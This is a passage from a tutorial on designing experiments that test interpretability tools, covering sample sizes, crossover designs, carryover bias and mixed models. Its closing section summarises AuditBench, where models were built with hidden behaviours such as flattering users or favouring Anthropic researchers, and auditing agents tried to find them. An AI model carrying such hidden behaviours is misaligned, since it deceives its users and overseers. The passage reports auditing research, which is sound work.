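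## Giving each analyst one tool or several

The invented study is between-subject because only 20 of its 40 analysts get the saliency tool. In a within-subject version, all 40 would look for faults twice, once with the tool and once without, with a different set of faults each time. This design can need fewer analysts, depending on how closely each person's two scores are related. However, carryover from the first round to the second can bias the results, and recruiting more analysts doesn't remove that bias.

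### How many analysts each design needs

Let $N$ be the total number of analysts and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of their scores, which for simplicity is the same with and without the tool. In a between-subject study, each group has $N/2$ analysts, so each group's average has variance $2\sigma^2/N$. The variances of two independent averages add up, so the variance of the estimated tool value is

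$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{between}} = \frac{2\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{N} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}.$$

In a within-subject study, the researchers subtract each analyst's score without the tool from the same analyst's score with it. If $\rho$ is the correlation between one analyst's two scores, this difference has variance $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2 - 2\rho\sigma^2$. Averaging over $N$ analysts gives

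$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{within}} = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{N}.$$

Suppose the tool raises scores by half a standard deviation. For an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the usual 5% significance threshold, the true effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the power). The between-subject study needs $4 \times 2.8^2 / 0.5^2$, or about 126 analysts. With $\rho = 0.6$, the within-subject study needs $2 \times 0.4 \times 2.8^2 / 0.5^2$, or about 26. Corrections for small samples add one or two analysts to each number.

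Part of the saving comes from having each analyst work twice. Even if the two scores were unrelated, the within-subject study would need half as many people, though the same number of sessions. With $\rho = 0.6$, it also needs fewer sessions, 52 instead of 126. List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, cites simulations in which between-subject studies sometimes needed four to eight times as many participants. By the formulas above, that corresponds to correlations between 0.5 and 0.75.

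The difference matters most in small studies. *Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments* (Frattini, Fucci and Vegas, 2024) reviewed 67 experiments in which participants tried several methods in different orders. The median number of participants was 21. With 21 people, $\rho = 0.6$ and 80% power, a within-subject study can detect effects as small as about 0.55 standard deviations, while a between-subject study can detect only effects of 1.2 standard deviations or more.

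*Effect Sizes and their Variance for AB/BA Crossover Design Studies*, by Madeyski and Kitchenham, points out that researchers can calculate two different standardised effect sizes from a crossover experiment. In the example, the tool's effect is 0.5 standard deviations of analysts' scores. The differences between each analyst's two scores vary less than the scores themselves, so the same effect is 0.56 standard deviations of the differences, and with $\rho = 0.8$ it would be 0.79. A researcher who mistakes one effect size for the other when planning a study from an earlier paper will recruit the wrong number of people.

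### Why skill differences favour comparing people with themselves

Suppose an analyst's score is the sum of a lasting level of skill, with variance $\sigma_s^2$, and the luck of the session, with variance $\sigma_e^2$. If the tool adds the same amount for everyone, the correlation between an analyst's two scores is $\rho = \sigma_s^2/(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2)$, and the two variances become

$$\operatorname{Var}_{\text{between}} = \frac{4(\sigma_s^2+\sigma_e^2)}{N}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}_{\text{within}} = \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{N}.$$

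Skill cancels out of the second formula because each analyst brings the same skill to both sessions. In the invented study, novices find 4 faults on average without the tool and experienced debuggers find 10. Suppose the remaining variation, with a standard deviation of 2.5 faults, is all luck. If the researchers assigned analysts to groups at random without regard to skill, the between-subject estimate of the tool's value would have a standard error of about 1.4 faults. The within-subject estimate would have a standard error of about 0.6 faults, mostly from luck and slightly because the tool helps experienced debuggers more.

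In practice, the correlation between the same participant's results with different tools may be lower than expected. Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments*, examined software engineering experiments, where large differences in individual skill should produce high correlations. They found low correlations and concluded that this casts doubt on the validity of crossover designs in their field. They suggest that the cause may be poor training or toy tasks, which would also affect between-subject experiments. They recommend training participants more intensively and tracking their improvement before any formal test.

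Low correlations are plausible in interpretability studies too. An analyst can't search for the same fault twice, so the two sessions need different faults, and an analyst may know more about one set than the other. A pilot in which a few analysts do two sessions without the tool would give a rough estimate of the correlation before the researchers choose a design.

The analysis also has to use the pairing. In the ELIA study, every student used all three pages, but the paper reports a test meant for independent groups. Such a test treats differences between people as noise, which would make the confidence interval about 1.6 times as wide as it should be if $\rho = 0.6$.

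### Seeing who benefits

A between-subject study can't show how many people a tool helps, because nobody works in both conditions. If analysts with the tool find 2 more faults on average, that could mean that the tool helps everyone find 2 more, or that half find 6 more and half find 2 fewer.

List illustrates this with data from an experiment on sports card dealers, who quoted prices to male and female buyers without knowing they were in a study. In a between-subject comparison, which uses only the first quote from each of six dealers, women were quoted $1.67 more on average. When both quotes from each dealer are used, the average difference is $10. The paired quotes also show that three dealers quoted the woman a higher price, two quoted the same price and one quoted her a lower price.

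List argues that researchers can recover the whole distribution of individual effects when a within-subject design's assumptions hold. This is too optimistic for debugging scores, because each one includes luck. In the invented study, the tool raises scores by 1 fault for novices and 3 for experienced debuggers. It harms nobody, but with session luck of 2.5 faults, about 29% of analysts would score lower with it than without it. To tell real differences from luck, researchers would need several sessions per condition from each analyst, or a comparison between kinds of analyst.

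### PatchLens and Transformer Explainer

Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer in a between-subject design, where each participant used only one tool, to avoid knowledge transfer between the two. Both tools teach people how language models produce text, so someone who learned from one that a model produces text one token at a time would already know this when trying the other.

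Of the 61 non-experts, 32 used PatchLens. They answered an average of 7.44 of 13 knowledge questions correctly, compared with 8.66 for the Transformer Explainer users. The difference of −1.22 (interval −2.78 to 0.34) is inconclusive and smaller than the 2.20 questions the study could reliably detect. Reliably detecting a true difference of 1.22 would take about 200 participants. However, the interval makes a PatchLens advantage of more than about a third of a question unlikely.

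The groups also differed before they started. The Transformer Explainer group was more interested in learning about AI, by 0.67 standard deviations, while PatchLens users had seen more media coverage of AI (by 0.40) and used generative AI more often (by 0.26). A gap as large as 0.67 occurs by chance on a given measure only about once in a hundred studies, though the researchers looked at several measures. When they adjusted for two imbalanced measures, the estimate barely changed, to −1.28. Interest doesn't seem to explain the lead, but the adjustment can't correct for differences that nobody measured.

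One of those is prior knowledge. Participants took the knowledge test only after using their tool, because the researchers wanted to keep the session short and avoid revealing what the questions would cover. Without an earlier test, the researchers can't check whether one group already knew more or measure how much anyone learned.

The wording of the test may have favoured the Transformer Explainer group. The answers to one question all mention the model's weights, a term that Transformer Explainer uses but the PatchLens tutorial doesn't. Without that question, the difference shrinks to −0.91 out of 12.

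The study was large enough to detect big differences in behaviour. Twenty-one of the 32 PatchLens users wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 Transformer Explainer users. Some of this difference comes from the tools' design, since PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example on display.

### What changes when analysts see both conditions

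The two designs can give different answers even with unlimited participants. *Experimental methods* (Charness, Gneezy and Kuhn, 2012) describes experiments in economics and psychology that compared the designs and found that the results sometimes match and sometimes don't.

In one such experiment, which List summarises, Gneezy asked people to judge a salesman who lied about a car's condition. The lie cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000 in repairs. Of the people who saw only the $250 lie, 36% called it very unfair, compared with 18% of those who saw both lies, presumably because it looked mild next to the $1,000 one. If 50 people judged it in each design, the 18-point gap is uncertain by about 17 points either way, but its direction makes sense.

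The same contrast could affect analysts' ratings of interpretability tools. An analyst may rate a saliency map as very helpful after an hour with plain predictions, but useless after using a better tool. The contrast is less likely to affect the number of faults analysts find, since enthusiasm for a tool isn't enough to find a fault.

Greenwald (1976) argued in *Within-Subjects Designs* that a single condition is also a context that affects behaviour, so between-subject designs are not a safer standard. In his example, people take a reaction-time test in which a signal follows a wait. Those who always wait half a second learn to be ready at that moment, while those who get a mixture of waits form other expectations. An analyst who rates only one tool likewise has to compare it with something, perhaps the last software they used at work.

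Greenwald argues that a study's relevance to the outside world depends on whether participants encounter its conditions as people normally would. People usually read persuasive messages from several sources together, so an experiment comparing trustworthy and untrustworthy sources should show each person both. Patients with a phobia don't usually go through several rival therapies, so an experiment comparing therapies should give each patient only one.

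By this reasoning, a within-subject study suits an audit team that switches between several interpretability tools. A between-subject study is better for a company that will buy one tool and train new staff on it from their first day. Existing staff are a mixed case. They have already worked without the tool, often for years, so they will compare it with how they worked before, whichever design the researchers choose.

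Realism isn't always the priority in an experiment. Children normally watch both violent and harmless television, but Greenwald would still consider showing each child only one type of programme, because seeing one type could distort the test of the other. Researchers have a similar reason to test each analyst in only one condition if they want to know whether a tool's output contains useful information, rather than how a team would use it.

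Participants who see both conditions can also more easily guess what the study is about. Greenwald gives the example of workers whose room gets brighter or darker between sessions. If they notice, they may respond to what they think the researchers expect as well as to the light. He suggests changing the lighting too slowly for them to notice, or also changing several irrelevant things as a distraction.

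Analysts will always notice when a saliency tool appears on their screen. List calls such designs *overt*, and recommends within-subject designs without reservation only when participants don't notice the treatments, as with the card dealers. Researchers comparing two tools can at least give both neutral names and equally polished interfaces, so that nobody can tell which one the researchers built. Hiding the purpose is harder when the study compares a tool with no tool, because most people will assume the tool is supposed to help. They may then try harder with it, or give up sooner without it.

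A within-subject study also depends on people completing every condition. The developers in METR's study worked both with and without AI, and some left the tasks without AI unfinished. People can also drop out of a between-subject study because they don't like their condition, but each person is assigned only one.

List points out that if a within-subject study randomises the order of conditions, its first session is also a between-subject study, provided that participants don't change their behaviour because they expect a second session. If the second session is unusable, the researchers can still compare the conditions using the first. But this is a weak fallback for a study that is only just large enough for the within-subject comparison. With 26 analysts, 13 in each condition, the first session alone has only about a 25% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation.

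### Assigning tools within skill levels

Researchers can give each analyst only one condition and still gain much of the precision of a within-subject design. The simplest way is *stratified assignment*, which means sorting analysts by skill level and randomly assigning conditions within each level, as in the invented study.

As in the example with the classifier's maintainers, stratifying prevents one group from getting most of the stronger analysts by chance. Here it reduces the standard error from about 1.4 faults to 0.8. Without stratifying, the researchers would need about 120 analysts instead of 40 to reach that precision. The analysis must also compare analysts within each skill level, or the confidence interval will be wider than necessary. If the researchers recorded skill but forgot to stratify, comparing within levels afterwards recovers most of the benefit.

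Instead of grouping analysts into a few broad skill levels, researchers can pair analysts of similar skill and randomly give the tool to one member of each pair. According to *Within-Groups Designs*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter, such a study can be treated as a within-groups design, as if each pair were one person. If partners' scores correlate at 0.4, the number of analysts needed in the earlier example falls from 126 to 76. Grouping and pairing both rely on a good measure of skill, and matching by job title alone may help very little.

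### Pre-tests and each analyst's own baseline

A pre-test measures performance directly. Before the study begins, every analyst does a similar task without the tool. The researchers then compare analysts with similar pre-test scores, usually with a regression called analysis of covariance. If the correlation between pre-test and final scores is $r$, the variance of the estimated tool value falls from $4\sigma^2/N$ to about $4\sigma^2(1-r^2)/N$.

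Alternatively, researchers can subtract each analyst's baseline score from their final score. Hase and Bansal did this without a control group, so practice may account for part of their result. If a control group works twice without the tool, researchers can compare the two groups' average improvements, and the variance of the difference is $8\sigma^2(1-\rho)/N$.

The table shows how many analysts each design needs for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation, if $r$ and $\rho$ are equal.

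| Design | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between-subject, no pre-test | 126 | 126 | 126 |
| Between-subject, own baseline subtracted | 176 | 101 | 51 |
| Between-subject, adjusted for pre-test | 115 | 81 | 46 |
| Within-subject | 44 | 26 | 13 |

Subtracting the baseline makes the estimate less precise when the correlation between baseline and final scores is below 0.5. An analyst with a very high baseline was probably lucky as well as skilled, and subtracting the full score adds that luck to the result as noise. Regression reduces this problem by subtracting only part of the baseline, so it's the better choice in a randomised study.

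If scores on a full-length pre-test correlate at 0.6 with final scores, the pre-test reduces the number of analysts needed from 126 to 81 but increases the number of sessions from 126 to 162, because each analyst does two. A pre-test makes sense when analysts are harder to find than hours of their time, or when a short one predicts the final score almost as well as a full-length one. But it can also teach analysts the task or reveal what to look for.

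In the PatchLens study, a knowledge pre-test with a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome would have made the interval about a fifth narrower. With the same estimate of −1.22, it would have run from about −2.5 to 0.0, still inconclusive. Lincroft and colleagues did measure participants' confidence in their own AI abilities before and after they used the tools. It rose from 3.92 to 4.09 with PatchLens and fell from 3.94 to 3.84 with Transformer Explainer. Adjusted for the earlier ratings, the difference was 0.27 in favour of PatchLens, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.59.

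Good stratification weakens the case for a within-subject design. In the invented study with 40 analysts, the within-subject estimate is typically closer to the truth than an unstratified between-subject estimate as long as carryover biases it by less than about 1.2 faults. If the between-subject study is stratified, the bias must be less than about half a fault. With 200 analysts, that limit falls to about a quarter of a fault, because a larger sample reduces random error but not bias. The within-subject design is therefore most useful when analysts are scarce, their skills vary widely in ways that are hard to measure beforehand, and the first condition teaches them little they can use in the second.

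## Order, practice and carryover effects

In a within-subject study, researchers usually give half the analysts tool A and then tool B, and the other half B and then A. This is a *crossover design*, and varying the order is called *counterbalancing*. Counterbalancing removes some order effects completely and others only in part. In the invented study with 40 analysts, a remaining bias of about half a fault is enough to cancel the crossover design's advantage over a stratified between-subject study.

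### Practice, fatigue, favourable sequences and carryover

*Crossover Designs in Software Engineering Experiments: Benefits and Perils* (Vegas, Apa and Juristo, 2016) adapts medical guidance on crossover trials to experiments with programmers. It distinguishes several effects that can also occur in studies of interpretability tools, for example when an analyst looks for planted faults with a sparse autoencoder in one session and with activation patching in the next.

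*Practice* improves the analyst's second session because she has already learned how the researchers score an answer and how long to spend on one lead. *Fatigue* makes it worse, because by the third hour she skips checks she would have made in the first. Both are *period effects*, changes between sessions that are the same whichever tool she used first.

A *favourable sequence* is an order that leads to better results overall. If an analyst starts with the autoencoder, whose features already have labels, she can get used to the task before she has to learn anything difficult. If she starts with activation patching, she has to learn the task and how to design prompt pairs at the same time, and may stay confused for both sessions. Vegas and colleagues give a similar example from an experiment on software requirements. The students knew neither requirements nor the diagrams under test, so those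 who began without diagrams had only one new thing to learn at a time.

*Carryover* is an effect of the earlier tool itself on results with the later one. Suppose an analyst using the autoencoder finds that a feature for flattery causes a fault. In the next session, she uses activation patching to test for flattery straight away, which she wouldn't have thought of otherwise. Carryover can also be emotional. Vegas and colleagues discuss an experiment that compared Scala, a programming language new to the students, with Java, a familiar one. They suggest that students who got stuck with Scala first could become discouraged and then do worse with Java.

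Researchers often confuse practice with carryover, which matters because counterbalancing deals with practice but not carryover. Of the 38 papers with crossover experiments that Vegas and colleagues assessed, only two mentioned carryover, and both wrongly treated it as learning or fatigue.

### What cancels out and what doesn't

Let tool A be the autoencoder and tool B activation patching. In a first session, the average analyst finds 60% of the faults with A and 50% with B, so the true difference is 10 percentage points. Practice adds 4 points to each analyst's second session. Using A first adds a further $\lambda_A = 12$ points to the second session, and using B first adds a further $\lambda_B = 2$.

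| Order | First session | Second session | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A: 60 | B: 50 + 4 + 12 = 66 | −6 |
| B, then A | B: 50 | A: 60 + 4 + 2 = 66 | +16 |

B would appear 6 points better than A if everyone used A first, but A would appear 16 points better than B if everyone used B first.

Averaging the two orders gives 5 points, half the true difference. To see why, write $a$ and $b$ for the average first-session scores with A and B, and $\pi$ for the practice gain. Analysts who start with A have an average difference of $a - (b + \pi + \lambda_A)$, and those who start with B have $(a + \pi + \lambda_B) - b$. The average of the two is

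$$\frac{(a-b-\pi-\lambda_A)+(a-b+\pi+\lambda_B)}{2} = (a-b)+\frac{\lambda_B-\lambda_A}{2}.$$

The practice gain is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Carryover cancels only if both tools add the same amount to the next session. Here the estimate is off by (2 − 12)/2 = −5 points. If $\lambda_A$ were 24, B would rank above A in the study.

The formula is biased against the tool that teaches analysts more, because what they learn from it raises their scores with the other tool. It is also biased towards a tool that leaves analysts discouraged. If using A first lowered the next session's score by 6 points and B had no carryover, A's measured advantage would be 13 points.

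The same applies when the comparison is between a tool and no tool. In the invented study, analysts find 2 more faults with the saliency tool than without it. Suppose they also learn enough from an hour with the tool to find one extra fault in their next session without it, while an hour without the tool has no such effect. The crossover then estimates the tool's benefit at 1.5 faults, so one extra fault is enough to produce the half-fault bias.

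The practice gain also cancels only if the two orders get equal weight. If 60% of the analysts start with A and the researchers average everyone's difference, they get 0.6 × (−6) + 0.4 × 16 = 2.8 points. They should average within each order first and then take the midpoint of the two averages.

### First impressions of explanations

Several experiments have tested whether the order in which people see a model's correct and incorrect outputs matters. They suggest how long an early impression lasts and whom it affects, though they don't compare tools.

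Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed people 40 photographs of insects and other arthropods, each with a label and a saliency map. The classifier was simulated, with an entomologist writing the labels and drawing the maps, and 21 of the 40 labels were deliberately wrong. Some participants saw all the correct labels first, and the rest saw all the wrong ones first. All participants rated their trust in the system from 1 to 7 after every five photographs. The analysis covered 111 people, about half of whom had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology.

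Seeing the errors first significantly lowered average trust only among people with entomology training, probably because novices couldn't recognise the errors. Among trained participants who saw the correct labels first, 21 of 28 said their trust fell as the errors appeared. Only 8 of the 27 who saw the errors first said their trust rose later, although the last 19 labels were all correct.

If first impressions of a tool work the same way, carryover will be larger among experts than among novices. An expert whose first session goes badly because the target was an unlucky choice might distrust every explanation in the second session. But the study measured trust, and an expert who distrusts the explanations may still find just as many faults.

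Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, found that order affected performance. *Anchoring* means giving too much weight to early information. People who saw the system do well at first relied on it too much and made more mistakes, while people who saw its errors early underestimated the system.

In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues doubted that this result applies to debugging, because participants in the 2021 study chose which items to inspect and couldn't correct the system. They ran two larger experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it to the right place.

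In the first experiment, each participant saw 40 images, and the box was right on 60% of them. For one group, the boxes went from 40% correct in the first half to 80% in the second. For another they went from 80% to 40%, and for a third they stayed at 60%. The three groups' own accuracy was almost identical, at 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. The clearest order effect was on hard images with a wrong box, where participants' final answers overlapped with the box by 0.19 in the group that saw most errors early and by 0.24 in the other two groups.

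The second experiment is closer to a crossover. In the first session the boxes were 40%, 60% or 80% correct, depending on the group. Pesenti and colleagues then told everyone that the model was being updated and gave all groups the same second session. Agreement with the model was 0.63, 0.62 and 0.61, not a significant difference, and average accuracy was 0.78 in every group.

Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants may have reset their expectations when they heard about the update. Every group heard about it, so the experiment can't show whether the announcement was the reason. The results are still encouraging for studies that use a new target in each session and tell analysts so. But they only concern impressions of a model's reliability, and an analyst who has learned to look for flattery will still know to do so when the target changes.

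The 2020 and 2025 results may also differ because of the studies' designs. The entomologists saw about 20 errors or 20 correct labels in a row, whereas Pesenti and colleagues mixed right and wrong boxes throughout.

### Rest periods and new targets

Medical researchers prevent carryover with a *washout period*, a gap long enough for the first drug to leave the body. A break between sessions helps analysts recover from fatigue, but it can't make them unlearn a technique. Only three of the 67 crossover experiments reviewed by Frattini and colleagues had a washout period. One lasted 30 minutes, another lasted a day, and the length of the third was not reported. A long gap also gives participants time to study, or to tell each other where the faults are.

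Using a new target model in each session stops target familiarity from carrying over, but the targets may differ in difficulty. If everyone works on the easy target second, the difference looks like practice, and it cancels in the same way as long as it is the same for both tools. It is safer to vary the order of the targets as well, which takes four groups:

| Group | First session | Second session |
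|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool A, target 1 | Tool B, target 2 |
| 2 | Tool B, target 1 | Tool A, target 2 |
| 3 | Tool A, target 2 | Tool B, target 1 |
| 4 | Tool B, target 2 | Tool A, target 1 |

This also lets researchers tell the effect of practice apart from a difference in difficulty. However, analysts who talk between sessions can then give away faults that others haven't looked for yet.

How much carryover remains depends on the treatment. Romano, Scanniello and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Noise on Software Engineers' Performance*, had 42 students fix faults in two Java programs, with noise in one session and normal conditions in the other. The students did significantly worse with noise. A crossover with two programs suits this question well because noise can be turned off and doesn't teach students how to debug. Carryover is much harder to avoid with a tool that shows people how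 models fail, because they can still use what they learned after the tool is taken away.

Participants can do some of their practice before the scored tasks. Heltweg, Riehle and Schwarz (2025), in *Is spreadsheet syntax better than numeric indexing for cell selection?*, gave students an unscored warm-up task so they could learn the experiment's software. The students had also learned both kinds of syntax in a course, so they had less left to learn during the first scored task.

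### Using only the first session

Nothing can carry over into a first session, so comparing only first sessions gives an unbiased estimate, which is 60 − 50 = 10 points in the example. Gleaves and colleagues kept only first tests in their study of automated modelling systems. But a small study that compares only first sessions has little power, as the previous section explained.

For many years the standard advice in medicine was to test for carryover and discard the second session only if the test found some. The test compares analysts' total scores over both sessions. Those who use A first score 60 + 66 = 126, and those who use B first score 50 + 66 = 116. The difference of 10 is $\lambda_A - \lambda_B$, and half of it is the bias. The test is weak because it compares different people, so differences in skill don't cancel.

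With $N$ analysts, a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between an analyst's two scores, the variances are

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{tool difference}) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{N}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\text{estimated bias}) = \frac{2\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{N}.$$

If $\rho = 0.6$, the estimate of the carryover bias has twice the standard error of the tool-effect estimate it is supposed to check. A higher correlation between analysts' two scores makes the crossover's estimate of the tool effect more precise but its estimate of carryover less precise. The study of 26 analysts from the previous section had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation. If carryover cut that effect in half, the carryover test would have only about an 11% chance of detecting the carryover.

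Correcting for the estimated bias doesn't help either, because it gives the between-subject estimate the researchers were trying to avoid. The algebra shows that the corrected estimate always equals the first-session difference. In the example, adding the estimated bias of 5 points to the crossover estimate of 5 gives 10, which is that difference.

A positive test for carryover can also be a false alarm. Vegas and colleagues cite an analysis that tested 324 drug trials, each with two treatments and two orders, for carryover at the 10% level. About 32 positive results would be expected by chance, and the analysis found 37 for one outcome and 34 for another.

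Vegas and colleagues recommend keeping all the data even if carryover is significant, because dropping a session could distort the results of a small study. This makes sense if the carryover is small compared with the noise, but nobody can check that in a small study. Researchers should at least report the first-session difference alongside the estimate from all the data.

### Longer sequences

With a third session, a study can separate the tools' effects from carryover and still compare the tools within each analyst. Half the analysts use the tools in the order ABB and half in the order BAA. Suppose practice adds 4 points in the second session and 6 in the third, and carryover lasts only one session.

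| Order | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABB | 60 | 50 + 4 + 12 = 66 | 50 + 6 + 2 = 58 |
| BAA | 50 | 60 + 4 + 2 = 66 | 60 + 6 + 12 = 78 |

Doubling the first score in each order and subtracting the other two gives −4 for ABB and −44 for BAA. These differ by 40, and a quarter of that is 10, the true value. An analyst's skill cancels within each order because it is added twice and subtracted twice. Practice and carryover cancel when one order's result is subtracted from the other's, because practice is the same in both orders and each order contains both kinds of carryover once.

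The method works only if carryover fades after one session, which is plausible for a mood but less so for knowledge. If what analysts learn from a tool stays with them for the rest of the study, both groups gain 14 points from carryover in the third session, because by then both have used both tools. The scores become 70 and 80, and the same calculation gives 7.5. Comparing only the first and third sessions would give the right answer in this case, but 15 if carryover lasted for just one session. The researchers have to decide which duration is more realistic before they look at the data.

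People also become more familiar with a tool when they use it again. If activation patching is hard to learn and people score 8 points higher the second time they use it, but don't improve with the autoencoder, the original calculation gives 8 instead of 10. Some designs add groups that use the same tool twice (AA and BB) to measure how much people improve with a tool when nothing else changes.

More sessions don't always reduce the bias. Heltweg and colleagues had students alternate between two kinds of syntax over four tasks, in the order ABAB or BABA. If carryover lasts one session, three of the four tasks follow the other treatment, compared with one of two in the simple crossover. The bias grows from half of $\lambda_B - \lambda_A$ to three quarters of it, and the estimate in the example falls to 2.5. If the learning is permanent, carryover differs between the groups only in the second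 task, and the estimate is 7.5. Carryover was probably small in this study because the tasks were short and the students already knew both kinds of syntax.

### Comparing four tools

Four tools can be ordered in 24 ways, too many for most studies to use. Rotating the order (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) puts each tool in each position once, which balances practice effects but not carryover. B comes immediately after A in three of the four orders and never immediately after C or D, so B's results benefit most from what analysts learn while using A.

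A better set is ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each tool still appears once in each position, and comes straight after each of the others once. Vegas and colleagues call such a design balanced for carryover. With three tools, this balance requires all six possible orders. Massacci, Papotti and Paramitha have released an algorithm that constructs experimental designs for factors with two to five levels, with examples from security and software engineering.

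Balance reduces the bias in simple averages but doesn't remove it, because no tool follows itself. Analysts using tool A can benefit from what they just learned with B, C or D, but not from a previous session with A. With one-session carryover, the estimate of A minus B is therefore off by $(\lambda_B - \lambda_A)/4$, so the estimate in the example is 7.5. The rotated orders would give an estimate of 2.5 if $\lambda_D$ is also 2. A statistical model can remove the remaining bias from the balanced design, again assuming that carryover lasts one session.

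The design needs a multiple of four analysts, and each must be willing to do four sessions. Four hours of debugging will tire analysts more, and more of them will drop out.

### A mixed model for tool, session and order

A *mixed model* estimates all these influences together. It combines *fixed effects*, such as the difference between two particular tools, with *random effects*, which describe variation among people or things that the researchers sampled from a larger population. For analyst $i$ in session $j$, a suitable model is

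$$Y_{ij} = \mu + \tau_{\text{tool}} + \pi_j + \gamma_{\text{sequence}} + u_i + w_{\text{target}} + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\tau$ the effect of the tool, $\pi$ the effect of the session, and $\gamma$ the effect of the order in which the analyst used the tools. The analyst's skill is $u_i$, a random effect, $w$ is the difficulty of the target, and the last term is chance variation. With only two or three targets, it is better to treat difficulty as a fixed effect, because that is too few to estimate how much difficulty varies among targets in general.

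Vegas and colleagues apply a similar model to their own experiment, in which 22 students tested programs with two techniques in sessions a week apart. *Branch testing* chooses tests that exercise every branch of the code, and *equivalence partitioning* chooses them from the specification. The model estimated that students found 55.6% of the faults with branch testing and 46.5% with equivalence partitioning (p = 0.041). A test that treated the scores as coming from different people gave p = 0.267, and a paired test that ignored session and order gave p = 0.133. Part of the difference in p-values may come from the type of test, since these last two used only the ranks of the scores.

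The effect of order was not significant (p = 0.77), and the researchers concluded that there was no carryover. That conclusion is too strong for a study of 22 people. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the 95% interval for the carryover bias extends about 15 points on either side of the estimate, so the bias could easily be larger than the 9-point difference between the techniques. All the students also tested the same program first, so the statistical model can't separate the effect of practice from differences in the programs' difficulty.

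The model above has no term for carryover because a two-tool, two-session crossover can't estimate carryover and sequence effects separately. Its results come down to four averages, one for each session in each order. Overall level, tool, session and sequence use up all four. In the example the averages are 60 and 66 for the analysts who start with A, and 50 and 66 for those who start with B. At least three explanations fit them exactly:

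- **Carryover.** A is 10 points better, practice adds 4 points, and using A first adds 10 points more to the next session than using B first.
- **A favourable sequence.** A is 5 points better, practice adds 11 points, and starting with A raises both of an analyst's scores by 5 points compared with starting with B.
- **A tool difference that depends on the session.** A is 10 points better in the first session, but the tools are equally good in the second, perhaps because the second target is easy enough to debug with either.

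Researchers can't tell whether the true difference is 10 points or 5 by collecting more data of the same kind. They need other evidence, such as data from a longer sequence, groups that use one tool twice, or a separate between-subject study. For this reason, Vegas and colleagues recommend repeating an experiment with a different design.

### How often researchers deal with order

Software engineering researchers had little guidance on order, practice and carryover effects before Vegas and colleagues surveyed experiments from 2012 to 2014. In 58% of the 38 papers, researchers used a simple paired test without evidence that session, sequence and carryover effects could be ignored. In 29%, they used tests meant for independent groups.

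Frattini and colleagues later reviewed only papers that cited the resulting guidelines. They examined how each of the 67 experiments handled four threats: practice or fatigue, favourable sequences, differences between people, and carryover. They report in their summary that experimenters properly addressed only 29.5% of these threats, though in their detailed results they list 23.8% as included in the statistical model. Experimenters ignored 47% completely. They modelled carryover in two experiments (3%), tested it separately in six, and at least acknowledged it in another 17.

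Frattini and colleagues think that papers that don't cite the guidelines probably do worse. One of the reviewers, Vegas, also co-wrote the guidelines, so the review isn't an independent judgement of whether the advice is right. The 3% figure partly reflects the designs, since a model of a two-tool crossover that includes a sequence term can't also estimate carryover. Even if it could, with 21 people (the median in the review) and $\rho = 0.6$, the 95% interval for the carryover bias would extend about 0.8 standard deviations on either side.

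A simpler improvement is to publish the average score and standard deviation for each tool in each session and order. For two tools this takes four rows, from which readers can calculate the first-session difference. In the example, they would see that A's lead fell from 10 points in the first session to zero in the second, which the overall estimate of 5 does not show.

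## Language model agents as analysts

An *agent* is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses its next step until it is ready to answer. Many recent tests of interpretability tools use agents as the analysts because experts are scarce and an agent can start the same investigation hundreds of times with no memory of earlier attempts, which a person can't do.

### Skill and practice in an agent

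An agent's prior skill comes mostly from its underlying language model, so researchers can change it by switching models. Its tool familiarity can come from the model's training data, instructions in the prompt, or practice during a run. The logit lens dates from 2020, so a recent model's training data probably covers it, but for a tool released last month, the model may have only the instructions in its prompt. An agent, like an engineer who has written thousands of prompts, starts out far more familiar with ordinary chat than with any interpretability tool.

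People can keep learning for weeks, but an agent normally loses what it learned when the run ends. An agent misled by a display will therefore probably repeat the mistake in later runs until someone changes its instructions or the model, whereas a person may be more careful the next day.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of this kind in *AuditBench*. They built 56 target models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours include flattering the user, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

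The agent could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it narrowed its findings to ten guesses. A run succeeded if a separate model judged that any guess matched the hidden behaviour. Each condition had 896 runs, 16 per target.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
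| One of three plain sampling tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |

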